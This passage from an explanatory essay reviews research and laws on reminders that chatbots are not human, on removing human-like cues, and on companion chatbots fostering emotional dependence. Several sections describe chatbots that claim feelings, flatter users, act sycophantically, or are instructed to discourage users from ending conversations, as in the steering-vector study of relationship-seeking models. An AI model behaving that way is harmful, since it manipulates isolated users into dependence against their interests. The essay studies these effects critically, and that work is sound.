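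The intent disclosure made people feel about 5 points colder towards the chatbot than the label alone did. A similar disclosure can't be expected to weaken an attachment by the same amount, because these participants had known the chatbot for only a few minutes and had no reason to care about it. Someone who has confided in Mia for a year has many memories of feeling better after a conversation, and one sentence about the company's instructions would have to outweigh them.

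The content of the instructions would matter too. A campaign tries to change people's opinions whether they like it or not, so they have a reason to resist once they find out. But instructions to be kind and supportive match what a companion's user wants, and he might even find them reassuring. He would have more reason to object if he learned that the company had told Mia to discourage him from ending a conversation.

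He would also see the notice every day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. They also note that the experiment couldn't show whether the disclosure would make people avoid the chatbot, because everyone had to complete two rounds of conversation. The intent disclosure didn't make people leave as soon as they were allowed to. Those who saw it wrote an average of 3.4 messages, compared with 3.0 in the group without a label. An intent disclosure could therefore make users more critical of a companion without making them spend less time with it.

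### The case against reminders

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper, *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that reminders may not prevent emotional dependence and could deepen it or distress some users.

Their first premise is that people in relationships with chatbots know that their companions are not human and become strongly attached anyway. UW-Milwaukee's summary of the paper, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, refers to multiple studies that found direct evidence of this. Two months before Newsom signed Adam's Law, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a paper by Fraser and colleagues that made the same point.

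This evidence shows that knowing a chatbot is a machine isn't enough to prevent attachment. A reminder might still help, because people can know something without having it in mind. A man who would say that Mia is a program if a friend asked him may not think about it during a conversation at midnight.

The next premise is that people confide in a chatbot partly because it isn't human. They expect that it won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. Campos-Castillo says evidence suggests that this expectation leads them to confide. If she is right, reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could draw attention to the quality that makes it feel safe.

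In Higley's interview, Campos-Castillo says that decades of research show that sharing intimate details can strengthen emotional attachment. Since a reminder could lead a user to confide more, it could also make the user more attached.

Evidence supports both premises, but the conclusion about reminders is an inference, and it is in tension with the first part of the argument. If users are so aware of talking to a machine that a reminder can't weaken their attachment, it is hard to see how the same reminder could encourage them to confide. A reminder might bring the machine's discretion to mind without making it seem less caring, but it could just as well do the opposite. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't have to settle this, because they only claim that reminders might backfire. A lawmaker deciding whether to require reminders would need to know which effect is stronger.

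A separate argument is that reminders could cause distress. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox", in which chatbots comfort people who are also sad that their companions are not human. Laestadius warns that reminding an isolated person of this "may backfire by making them feel even more alone". There is direct evidence of the sadness, but the claim that a message every three hours would make it worse is also an inference. It is plausible, especially if the message appears while someone is describing a loss.

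Campos-Castillo suggests that, in the most extreme case, a reminder might make a vulnerable person want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. She cites the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed this wish. She also mentions two teenagers who used chatbots before their deaths and wrote in their notebooks about moving to another reality, a theme of some online communities. She says it is unclear whether those communities led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health problems led to both. These accounts don't describe a reminder as the trigger, so they are a reason to word reminders carefully, but not evidence that reminders cause suicidal thoughts.

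Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send them and when to pause them. For example, a reminder might do little harm to someone asking about a film but more to someone talking about being lonely. New York's fixed maximum interval between reminders gives a company little room to wait for a better moment in a long conversation. Adam's Law only requires its notice to appear periodically, so a company could time it more carefully.

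### The case for reminders

Laestadius's criticism is about "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". California's lawmakers were mostly concerned with children, who may have a weaker grasp of what they are talking to. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the American Academy of Pediatrics in California argues that adolescents may struggle to distinguish human relationships from sophisticated interactions with AI, and warns that vulnerable young people may come to see a chatbot as a trusted confidant.

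If some children are confused in this way, a reminder gives them information that adult users already have. But the letter supports a bill on sexually explicit material, not one on reminders, and the quoted passage doesn't specify how many adolescents are confused or about what. A teenager may know that a companion is software and still think it cares about her. A message that the chatbot is "not human" doesn't address that belief, whereas New York's wording is at least meant to.

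Lawmakers also argue that companies encourage attachment on purpose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said in a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that chatbot platforms "are designed to create dependency". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), 42 state attorneys general have described human-like design as one of several "dark patterns", or designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices. On this view, human-like design affects even users who know they are talking to a machine, so they still need protection, and a reminder can slightly offset the design's effect.

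A reminder may be too small a change. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, complained in 2025 that chatbots' design conveys a misleading sense of humanness despite the reminders that products already contain. His point supports rules on design at least as much as more reminders. Adam's Law includes both, along with time limits.

SB 243's reminder might also help minors regardless of what they believe about the chatbot. It tells them to take a break, and the interruption might help them notice how long they have been talking. But the message also tells them that the chatbot isn't human. If teenagers talked less after seeing it, nobody could tell which part of the message was responsible, or whether any interruption would have worked as well.

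Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that designers should build in moments that interrupt the illusion of talking to a person and gently remind users of the system's limits. His main worry was that people would come to believe that AI systems are conscious, so his proposal is aimed more at that belief than at emotional dependence.

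The experiments with the Nao robot give his idea some support, since children felt less close to the robot only when it described its own limits. A chatbot that steps out of its role might likewise affect users more than a banner does. But a man who has talked to Mia for a year might feel that she had briefly disappeared, the kind of distress Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. He might also learn to wait for the interruption to pass, as people do with advertisements.

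### What a trial would have to measure

In February 2026, Campos-Castillo told Higley that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's later experiment nor the robot experiments measured emotional dependence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion and warmth in a single conversation, and the robot experiments measured how close children felt to a robot they had just met.

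A trial of whether reminders reduce emotional dependence would need to randomly assign users of a companion app to different notices and follow them for months. It would have to measure users' distress when the app is unavailable as well as their hours on it, since a user can cut back and still be distressed without it. It would also have to measure any loneliness and distress that the notices themselves cause. If a reminder made most users slightly less dependent but made a few isolated people much worse, the average result could hide that harm.

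Adam's Law may produce some relevant evidence. By 1 January 2028, companies that allow children to use companion chatbots must test their interfaces with children and parents to check that people can find and use the safety features. Larger companies will also need an independent audit by 2029, and the auditor must describe how it tested whether the company's protective measures work. A company could satisfy the first requirement by showing that children notice and understand the message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, nearly everyone remembered the AI label, but it made almost no difference to the chatbot's influence.

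## Making the system sound and look less human

Even under a banner that identifies Mia as an AI system, the chatbot can still tell the man that it missed him all day. Designers can change the replies themselves by removing human-like cues, which are features of wording, voice or interface that encourage users to anthropomorphize the chatbot.

Suppose the man writes at midnight that his father is in hospital and he can't sleep. The table shows one possible reply and two ways to change it.

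| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Original | Oh no, I'm so worried about you both. I'm here all night if you want to talk. |
| Human-like cues removed | Trouble sleeping is common when a parent is in hospital. This chat is available all night. |
| Seam revealed | Oh no, I'm so worried about you both. I'm here all night if you want to talk. (The company has instructed the model to express worry when a user mentions illness.) |

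Removing the human-like cues means the chatbot no longer suggests that somebody is worried, but it teaches the man nothing about the system. Revealing the seam gives him new information, though the worried words remain. Making a chatbot sound like a machine therefore doesn't necessarily show users more of how it works.

In 2023, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman noticed that ChatGPT had refused a request with the words "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." He suggested a refusal explaining that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests, according to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill quoted in FlowingData (2025). His version drops the apology and the "I" and tells the user which company is responsible.

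### What people change to make a text less human

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collected ways of making a chatbot's output less human-like, starting with 20 earlier papers. Eleven proposed changes to a system's output, but only five of those tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism.

To find more ideas, the researchers asked 350 Americans to highlight whatever seemed human-like in replies from language models and rewrite the replies to seem less human. Each person worked on four of the 700 replies, and two people saw each reply. At least one of the two found something human-like in about 80% of the replies.

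Of the 28 types of change in the final inventory, 19 remove something, such as apologies, compliments, opinions, follow-up questions or the word "I". Five add something, such as a source or a statement of what the system can't do, and the other four adjust the style or correct mistakes.

Some participants objected to features that a useful reply can hardly avoid. A long, thorough answer seemed to show that the system had considered the question, and even responding to the user at all seemed human. Participants also corrected factual and grammatical errors because these seemed human. People often expect machines not to make mistakes, and if a mechanical style strengthens that expectation, it could make wrong answers more convincing and increase overreliance.

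Participants disagreed about whether expressing uncertainty makes a system seem more human. Some removed words such as "maybe" because doubting seemed to require a mind. Even the line "Confidence: 100%" suggested to one person "some degree of sentience and ability to consider its likelihood of being right". A designer might display such a number to show users the machinery, but some users would take it as a sign of self-awareness. Other participants added expressions of uncertainty, especially on matters of opinion, so that the system wouldn't seem to have its own views.

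The rewrites show what people notice when they look for human-like language. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether new readers would anthropomorphize the rewritten replies less, and some edits clearly failed to remove human-like claims. One participant changed a chatbot's claim that it had been "a young teenager from 2008 to 2012" to a claim that it had been a young AI in those years, which still implies that it had a childhood.

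### A pronoun and a voice

The word "I" is the easiest cue to remove, and people in that study almost always saw it as a sign that the system had a sense of self. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested how much it matters in *Believing Anthropomorphism* by having 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to an imitation chatbot. Each answer began with "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half, and was otherwise the same. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated voice.

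The pronoun did not affect how much people anthropomorphized the system or, overall, how accurate they thought its answers were. People rated answers about medication as more accurate when the system used "I", but answers about careers as less accurate. The researchers speculate that "I" may have made the medication answers sound like an expert's and the career answers sound like somebody's personal opinion.

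The voice had a clearer effect. People who heard it anthropomorphized the system more and rated its answers as more accurate, although the words were identical. They didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they saw 20 times, while the voice lasted for the whole answer. A designer who only replaces "I" with "the system" may therefore achieve little.

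The experiment relied on ratings, so it can't show whether people who heard the voice would have accepted more wrong answers.

### Admitting doubt

It is harder to decide whether a chatbot should express uncertainty, because an overreliant user needs some reason to doubt it. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how expressions of uncertainty affected 404 people. They answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an imaginary AI search engine, half of which were wrong.

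In one group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers added these phrases to both right and wrong answers. The table shows the estimates from their statistical model.

| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the system | Answered correctly |
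|---|---|---|
| Answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. A further analysis suggests that accuracy rose because they accepted fewer wrong answers. People who never saw the system were the most accurate, because it was wrong half the time. Expressing doubt would have less room to help if the system were more accurate.

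Expressing doubt helped even though it was no more common on wrong answers, probably because people could check the answers. People in the first-person group said they had used their own web search for about 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. A search tends to confirm a right answer and expose a wrong one. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on Nobel laureates, readers had little to check the passages against, and a dissenting passage made them doubt right and wrong answers about equally.

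People in the first-person group were also about as accurate when the system's answers expressed no doubt (73.6%) as when they did (75.7%). Perhaps seeing doubt in some answers made people more careful with all of them.

These results are puzzling if people take doubt as a sign of a mind. According to premise 4a, people who anthropomorphize less accept fewer wrong answers, so a more human-sounding phrase should have increased overreliance, but the phrase seems to have reduced it.

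One explanation is that the phrase didn't make the system seem more human. People rated its human-likeness at 3.00 out of 5 with first-person doubt and 3.07 without any, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues' participants had searched each reply for human-like phrases, whereas these people judged the whole system after eight questions.

More importantly, "I'm not sure" contains a warning as well as a pronoun, and a designer who deletes such phrases because they sound human will delete the warning too. This happened in one of the rewrites in *Dehumanizing Machines*. The original reply guessed at pets with "maybe" and "probably", but the edited version stated as fact that all three breeds of dog were very popular in the UK. A phrase of doubt reveals a seam only if it reflects how often the system is wrong, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that models'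 expressions of confidence and doubt were often a poor guide to whether they were right.

The experiment doesn't establish that the word "I" made the doubt effective. The improvement with impersonal doubt was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two kinds of doubt in agreement or accuracy. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of answers without doubt and 70.9% of answers with it, a larger drop than in the first-person group. The clearest difference between the wordings was that people who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the system again.

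### Warmth and competence

Another experiment helps explain why a warning can matter more than a human-like tone. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and separately varied its competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly students, tried every combination and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

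| Change in the chatbot | Effect on perceived human-likeness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| From minimal to maximal warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| From minimal to maximal competence | Not significant | +2.31 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, while trust depended mostly on competence. Admitting doubt probably makes a chatbot seem less competent, so it could reduce trust a lot without making the chatbot seem less human. Making a chatbot colder would make it seem much less human, with a smaller effect on trust.

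Warmth also made people feel closer to the chatbot, so it is the more relevant cue for emotional dependence. But more than three quarters of warmth's effect on human-likeness came from the step between minimal and medium warmth. Reducing warmth from maximal to medium made no significant difference to human-likeness or trust. A company that only cut a few compliments and exclamation marks from Mia's replies might therefore change very little.

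### Replacing the chat partner

So and colleagues focus on the interface, because even a neutrally worded reply looks like a message from a person if it appears in a messaging window. They arrange alternatives along a spectrum of metaphors. At the "anti-anthropomorphic" end, the interface could expose the system's workings by resembling a generator that displays the energy each reply uses, or a data centre. Their example of the data centre metaphor is TalkTuner, which shows users what the model has inferred about them.

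At the "hyper-anthropomorphic" end, designers exaggerate human-like cues to the point of discomfort. One existing example is Eyecam, a webcam in silicone flesh that moves and blinks like a human eye. Another example, imagined by So and colleagues, is a chatbot in the form of an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, to make its flattery look hollow. The idea comes from Bertolt Brecht's theatre, which made familiar things strange so that the audience would think about a character instead of identifying with it.

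Exaggeration, which So and colleagues haven't tested on users, is risky because it adds the cues that other designers try to remove. A user who is fond of Mia might simply enjoy the applause.

Other designs replace the conversation partner with an object. So et al. describe a boombox that uses AI to compose music to suit the user's dancing, and a robotic parrot that sits on the user's shoulder to suggest that a language model imitates speech without understanding it. The boombox has little that a user could mistake for a person, but it can't answer questions. It is less clear that the parrot would reduce attachment, since people also become attached to parrots.

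In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan recommend that companies pass all AI speech through a ring modulator, a device that multiplies the voice by a steady tone. A 30-hertz tone, for example, turns the part of a voice at 200 hertz into two sounds at 170 and 230 hertz. The BBC used this effect for the Daleks, the robotic villains of *Doctor Who*. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a tone between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20%, so that the robotic sound mixes with the natural voice.

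They argue that a spoken label isn't enough, because people may hear only a second of a recording or may not know the language. A robotic sound works in both cases and needs very little computing power. It combines the two approaches by removing a human-like cue and letting the listener know that the speaker is a machine.

Schneier and Raghavan expect scammers to ignore the rule, but think it would still cover most AI voices, which come from major companies. They also write that the effect leaves speech intelligible, but some of the blog's readers disagreed after listening to the samples. One with some hearing loss could barely understand the strongest version, and several thought it sounded like a bad phone line. Another suggested making the voices less expressive instead.

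Cohn and colleagues' results are a reason to pay attention to voices, but their study compared a voice with plain text, not a natural voice with a robotic one. A robotic voice might still make a system seem more human than text does. Listeners who already know they are talking to a machine may also learn little from a robotic voice, just as people learned little from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label.

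### The case for human-like design

In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue that research on anthropomorphism pays too much attention to risks. People already know how to hold a conversation, so a system that converses like a person takes less effort to use. They cite work in which human-like agents gave students realistic practice, helped patients in virtual consultations and made legal reasoning tools accessible to people without legal training.

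They treat human-likeness as a setting that designers should match to the system's purpose and abilities rather than maximize. A tool that completes code needs few human-like cues, while a companion needs more. If a system seems more human than its abilities justify, users will expect too much of it. On this view, removing every cue would be as much of a mistake as adding cues without thought.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people trusted automation more after working with a chatbot than before, and that human-like features created closeness and a sense of being on a team. This is evidence that such features can make people willing to work with a system. But higher trust is a benefit only if the system deserves it, and the paper warns that these features could make manipulation and scams easier.

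The company also chooses how human the system seems, and its goals may differ from the user's. In *Robert* (Hindi, 2025), Lionel Robert, an expert on human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, describes dependence as "problematic" for users but "good for business". With a coding tool, both the company and the user want the code to work, but the amount of warmth that earns a companion app the most revenue may be more than is good for a lonely user.

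### Do people want a human-like chatbot?

The evidence on what users prefer is mixed. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people in ten countries after a short chat about everyday topics, 76.2% said they would like a more human-like AI system. But when people choose between actual replies, they tend to prefer the less human-like one, as Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found in *HumT DumT*. Their measure uses GPT-2 to estimate whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said". Leaving out some averaging, it is

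$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

On a measure of how human-like text sounds, a greeting such as "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. The researchers applied the measure to five sets of choices between replies. People made the choices in four sets, and an AI model made them in the fifth. In all five, the preferred replies had lower scores on average. The gap was small, about 4% at its widest, and for greetings there was no clear preference either way.

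People may have chosen the less human-like replies because those were more useful, not because they disliked a human-like tone. In one of the paper's examples, someone asked how to make a program run tasks asynchronously. The more human-like reply only promised to help, while the preferred reply began to explain how.

In a second, more direct test of tone, the researchers trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of replies from three of these collections. They chose pairs in which the preferred reply was the less human-like one. Raters then preferred the retrained model's reply for 40% of prompts and the original's for 36%, practically a tie. Some missed the friendliness, and others liked the shorter, more informative answers. One disliked an AI "implying that it's sorry". A general assistant can apparently lose some of its human-like tone without annoying its users, though Cheng, Yu and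 Jurafsky point to evidence that people want more empathetic language when they seek emotional support.

In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment with 2,400 people in several countries, the most human-like chatbot didn't gain more trust overall, but people wrote more to it. The chatbot also wrote more, so each side may have encouraged the other. In Brazil, human-like design increased people's reported trust, willingness to use AI again and sense of the AI as a friend. In Japan, a chatbot with a human name and an informal style, but without the warmer manner, lowered all three. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these national differences are tentative.

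*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) found no such differences between countries. The study used a model to simulate 2,240 conversations. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion in some way, for example by validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or calling the user "my darling". First 628 Americans rated the conversations, then 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria.

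In both studies, companion-like behaviour made readers like the chatbot slightly less and trust its information less. In the larger study, readers also found the chatbot less human-like. Claims of a relationship with the user tended to have the largest effects. If a chatbot's affection strikes people as fake, removing it could make the chatbot more believable and might increase the overreliance the designer hoped to reduce.

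However, these people were reading somebody else's conversation. A man who has heard Mia call him "my darling" every night for a year may look forward to it, even if it may make a stranger wince. Researchers have to let people talk to the chatbot themselves to find out how such behaviour affects them, as they have done with models steered to seek or avoid a relationship with the user.

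## Attachment in people who know it is a machine

A married father wrote on Reddit that he had played a prince in a chat app, with a chatbot as the female knight who protected him. He noticed he was spending more and more time in that world and uninstalled the app, which left him feeling empty. He wrote, "I know she was just lines of code", but insisted that his emotions had been real. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) quote his post in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study of how people experience the end of such relationships.

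His case is a problem for premise 4b, which holds that people who anthropomorphize a chatbot less depend on it less emotionally. He already accepted that he was talking to a machine, so showing him ten alternative replies from the knight, or a lesson on tokens, would only have taught him more about how it worked. Whether exposure to the machinery can help people like him depends on what their attachment is based on.

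### False belief or make-believe

On the false-belief account, people become attached to a chatbot because they think something inside it cares about them. Suppose the man who talks to Mia every evening believes, perhaps without putting it into words, that she is pleased when he comes back. If he learned that nobody is pleased, his attachment would lose its basis, as affection for a pen friend would if a marketing department turned out to be writing the letters. Showing him the machinery should help, as long as it addresses that belief.

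But he may be attached to things he is right about. Mia answers at midnight, responds to what he has just written and, if the application saves notes, brings up last week's argument with his brother. She can do all this without feeling anything, and a full explanation of the machinery wouldn't change any of it.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, reach a similar view from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers. They attribute attachment to replies that suit the moment, a history that carries over between chats, and a persona steady enough to seem like someone. Knowing that the chatbot was artificial didn't protect these users from guilt or grief. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew was not real.

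Make-believe is another explanation for how people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot as a depiction of a social agent, like a puppet or an actor's performance of Hamlet. Some people in the audience cry when Hamlet dies, though they know the actor is alive. On this view, the man can attribute feelings to the character Mia without attributing any to the software. Clark and Fischer wrote about robots, but a companion chatbot with a name and a personality fits their description well. Shanahan and colleagues similarly compare a chatbot to an improvising performer.

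Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, trace the idea of attachment to a depicted person back to early research on radio and television, which described audiences' one-sided bonds with the people or characters on air. Unlike a television character, a chatbot replies, which probably makes the bond easier to form.

If the make-believe account is right, questionnaires about anthropomorphism are hard to interpret. Someone who says that his chatbot cares about him may mean it the way a reader means that Anna Karenina is unhappy. His high score wouldn't then be evidence of a false belief that facts could correct. Showing him how the chatbot works might still interrupt his absorption, but the interruption may not last, just as film viewers usually become absorbed again after a microphone dips into the shot.

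Researchers sometimes exclude make-believe from their data. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 transcripts of role-played stories before looking for emotional overreliance, because a user's lines in a story may not express his own feelings. The precaution is sensible, but it would have excluded the prince and his knight.

Each account may be true of different people, but they differ on what happens when a user's belief changes and the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. Attachment should weaken if it rests on a false belief, and mostly survive if it rests on responsiveness or make-believe. The Dutch experiments with children nearly tested this, but the children's closeness to the robot fell only when the robot itself described what it lacked, which also changed its behaviour. Researchers who study adults have mostly varied the chatbot's behaviour and then measured both belief and attachment.

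### Models steered towards a relationship

The most detailed of these experiments comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a Llama model with 70 billion weights to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user.

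They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal state while the model runs. To find one, they generated pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and personal and the other formal and distant. Training then searched for a vector that made the warm reply more probable when they added it at the model's layer 31, and the distant reply more probable when they subtracted it. If $h$ is the ordinary state at that layer and $v$ is the vector, the steered model continues from

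$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ sets the dose. At a dose of 1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Instructions in a prompt can produce similar manners, but in simulated chats, models that had only instructions often dropped them when a user asked for a different style. The steered models barely changed.

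Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five doses between −1 and 1. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model received summaries of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later.

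The table compares people whose models sought a relationship with people whose models avoided one. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
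| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the start and end only |
| Seeing the model as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 | Measured at the end only |

People grew sadder about stopping while they enjoyed the model's friendliness less. About 23% of participants showed both changes. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting something from liking it, and a person can come to want something more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters.

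These are early signs, not a diagnosis. The 23% includes anyone whose two trends ran in the relevant direction, however slightly, and feeling sad on a Friday that the week's chats are over is far from needing a chatbot. Most of the increase in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

A behavioural test gave similar but less consistent results. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Overall, people said goodbye to relationship-avoiding models about as often as to relationship-seeking ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

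### What the doses suggest about belief

The experiment only partly supports the false-belief account. Relationship-seeking models increased both attachment and the belief that AI is conscious. But the belief rose steadily with the dose, while attachment was highest for the moderately warm model (dose 0.5) and lower for the warmest (dose 1).

This doesn't rule out some influence of belief. Constant declarations of feeling may have put people off and hidden an effect of belief. The questions were also about AI assistants in general, so they didn't measure what people thought of the model they had talked to for a month. The location of the peak still matters, because the typical model released in 2025 behaved like the steered model at a dose of about 0.28. A company that made such a model a little warmer would move it towards the point of greatest attachment.

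The published coefficients imply that sadness about stopping rose by roughly 2.5 points a week at a dose of 1 and by 1.3 points a week with the cold models, at a dose of −1. Regular contact therefore seems to have produced some attachment even when the model avoided every friendly gesture.

Discussing personal matters instead of policy also raised people's reliance by 8.6 points, while the model's relationship-seeking behaviour raised it by 2.7. Reliance here meant acting on the model's advice or wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. If confiding in a chatbot increases reliance more than its human-like manner does, people may come to rely on it without believing that it feels anything.

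But in the experiment, giving the model summaries of earlier conversations hardly affected attachment, although participants clearly noticed the difference. This gives little support to the idea that people become attached because a chatbot remembers them. Warmth may have partly substituted for memory, since participants whose models had no memory thought the relationship-seeking ones remembered them better.

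The steering changed many of the model's behaviours at once. A relationship-seeking model claimed feelings, which could encourage a false belief, but it also showed more interest in the user, which could create attachment without any false belief. It was also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. Kirk and colleagues therefore can't tell which of these changes made people sad to stop talking to it. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI model, but its behaviour still changed how attached they became. The result is better evidence for making chatbots less warm than for explaining them to people who already know what they are.

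### Why mediation is weaker evidence

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, examined the role of anthropomorphism more directly. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On average, chatting with Replika made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships.

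Among the people who had used Replika, those who most wanted company at the start anthropomorphized it more, and those who anthropomorphized it more reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that a desire for company leads people to see the chatbot as human-like, which in turn gives it more influence on their lives.

A mediation analysis estimates two relationships and multiplies them. Let $X$ be the desire for company, $M$ anthropomorphism and $Y$ the reported impact. Leaving out constants and random error, the model is

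$$M = aX \qquad\qquad Y = c'X + bM$$

The indirect effect, the part that passes through anthropomorphism, is $a \times b$. With invented numbers, if each extra point of desire goes with 0.5 points more anthropomorphism ($a$), and each extra point of anthropomorphism goes with 0.4 points more impact ($b$), the indirect effect is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

We can interpret $b$ causally only if nothing else links anthropomorphism to the reported impact. Assigning anthropomorphism at random would ensure this, because chance would make people with high and low anthropomorphism alike in every other respect. But Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned Replika, not anthropomorphism. People who came to see it as human-like may also have confided in it more, and the confiding could have affected their relationships. As with the robot that described its own limits, cause and effect may also run the other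 way, if people who notice that their chats have affected them conclude that Replika must be more than a program. The same equations could fit equally well whichever explanation is true.

The study also didn't measure emotional dependence. Participants rated how harmful or helpful Replika had been to their relationships on a seven-point scale, and the researchers scored each answer by its distance from the neutral midpoint. A user whom the chatbot encouraged to phone her sister more often could therefore get the same score as a user who stopped phoning her sister. Even proof that anthropomorphism causes such effects wouldn't establish premise 4b.

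### Voices and hours of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI tested whether a livelier, more human-like voice makes chatbot users more dependent. They assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly changed loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

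In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, adding a voice made people anthropomorphize a system more. Together, the two studies suggest that a cue can increase anthropomorphism without increasing dependence, which counts against premise 4b. But the studies used different chatbots and voices, and the trial may have missed a small effect.

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they were given. Those who trusted it more and felt more socially attracted to it were also more dependent. The trial didn't randomise how much people used the chatbot, so it can't show whether heavy use causes dependence or whether dependent or lonely people use chatbots more.

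Two other experiments did control use. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a French trial in which half of 12,365 adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They found the conversations pleasant, but they became lonelier than the other half and ate more meals alone. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 ChatGPT users' access to AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.1 standard deviations more than the one-day break, and people met others in person more often.

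Most of the ChatGPT users wanted help with practical tasks, not company, and some of them asked friends or colleagues once the assistant was gone. A chatbot can evidently take the place of other people for users who have no false belief about its feelings and no particular fondness for it. Neither experiment showed users the chatbot's machinery, but doing so wouldn't give these users a reason to ask a colleague instead.

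People who already use AI companions may also carry their attachment over to a new chatbot. Hwang and colleagues had 110 such people chat once a week with a plain, generic chatbot. By the third week, the participants had begun to see it in a similar way to their own companions. If habits of relating to chatbots carry over like this, removing human-like cues from one product may do little to reduce attachment in people who formed those habits on another.

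### Replika in 2023

Companies have sometimes exposed a companion chatbot's machinery by accident. When its character changes overnight, all its users can see that its affection depended on the company's software. If the false-belief account is right, some of them should conclude that there was never anyone there and lose interest.

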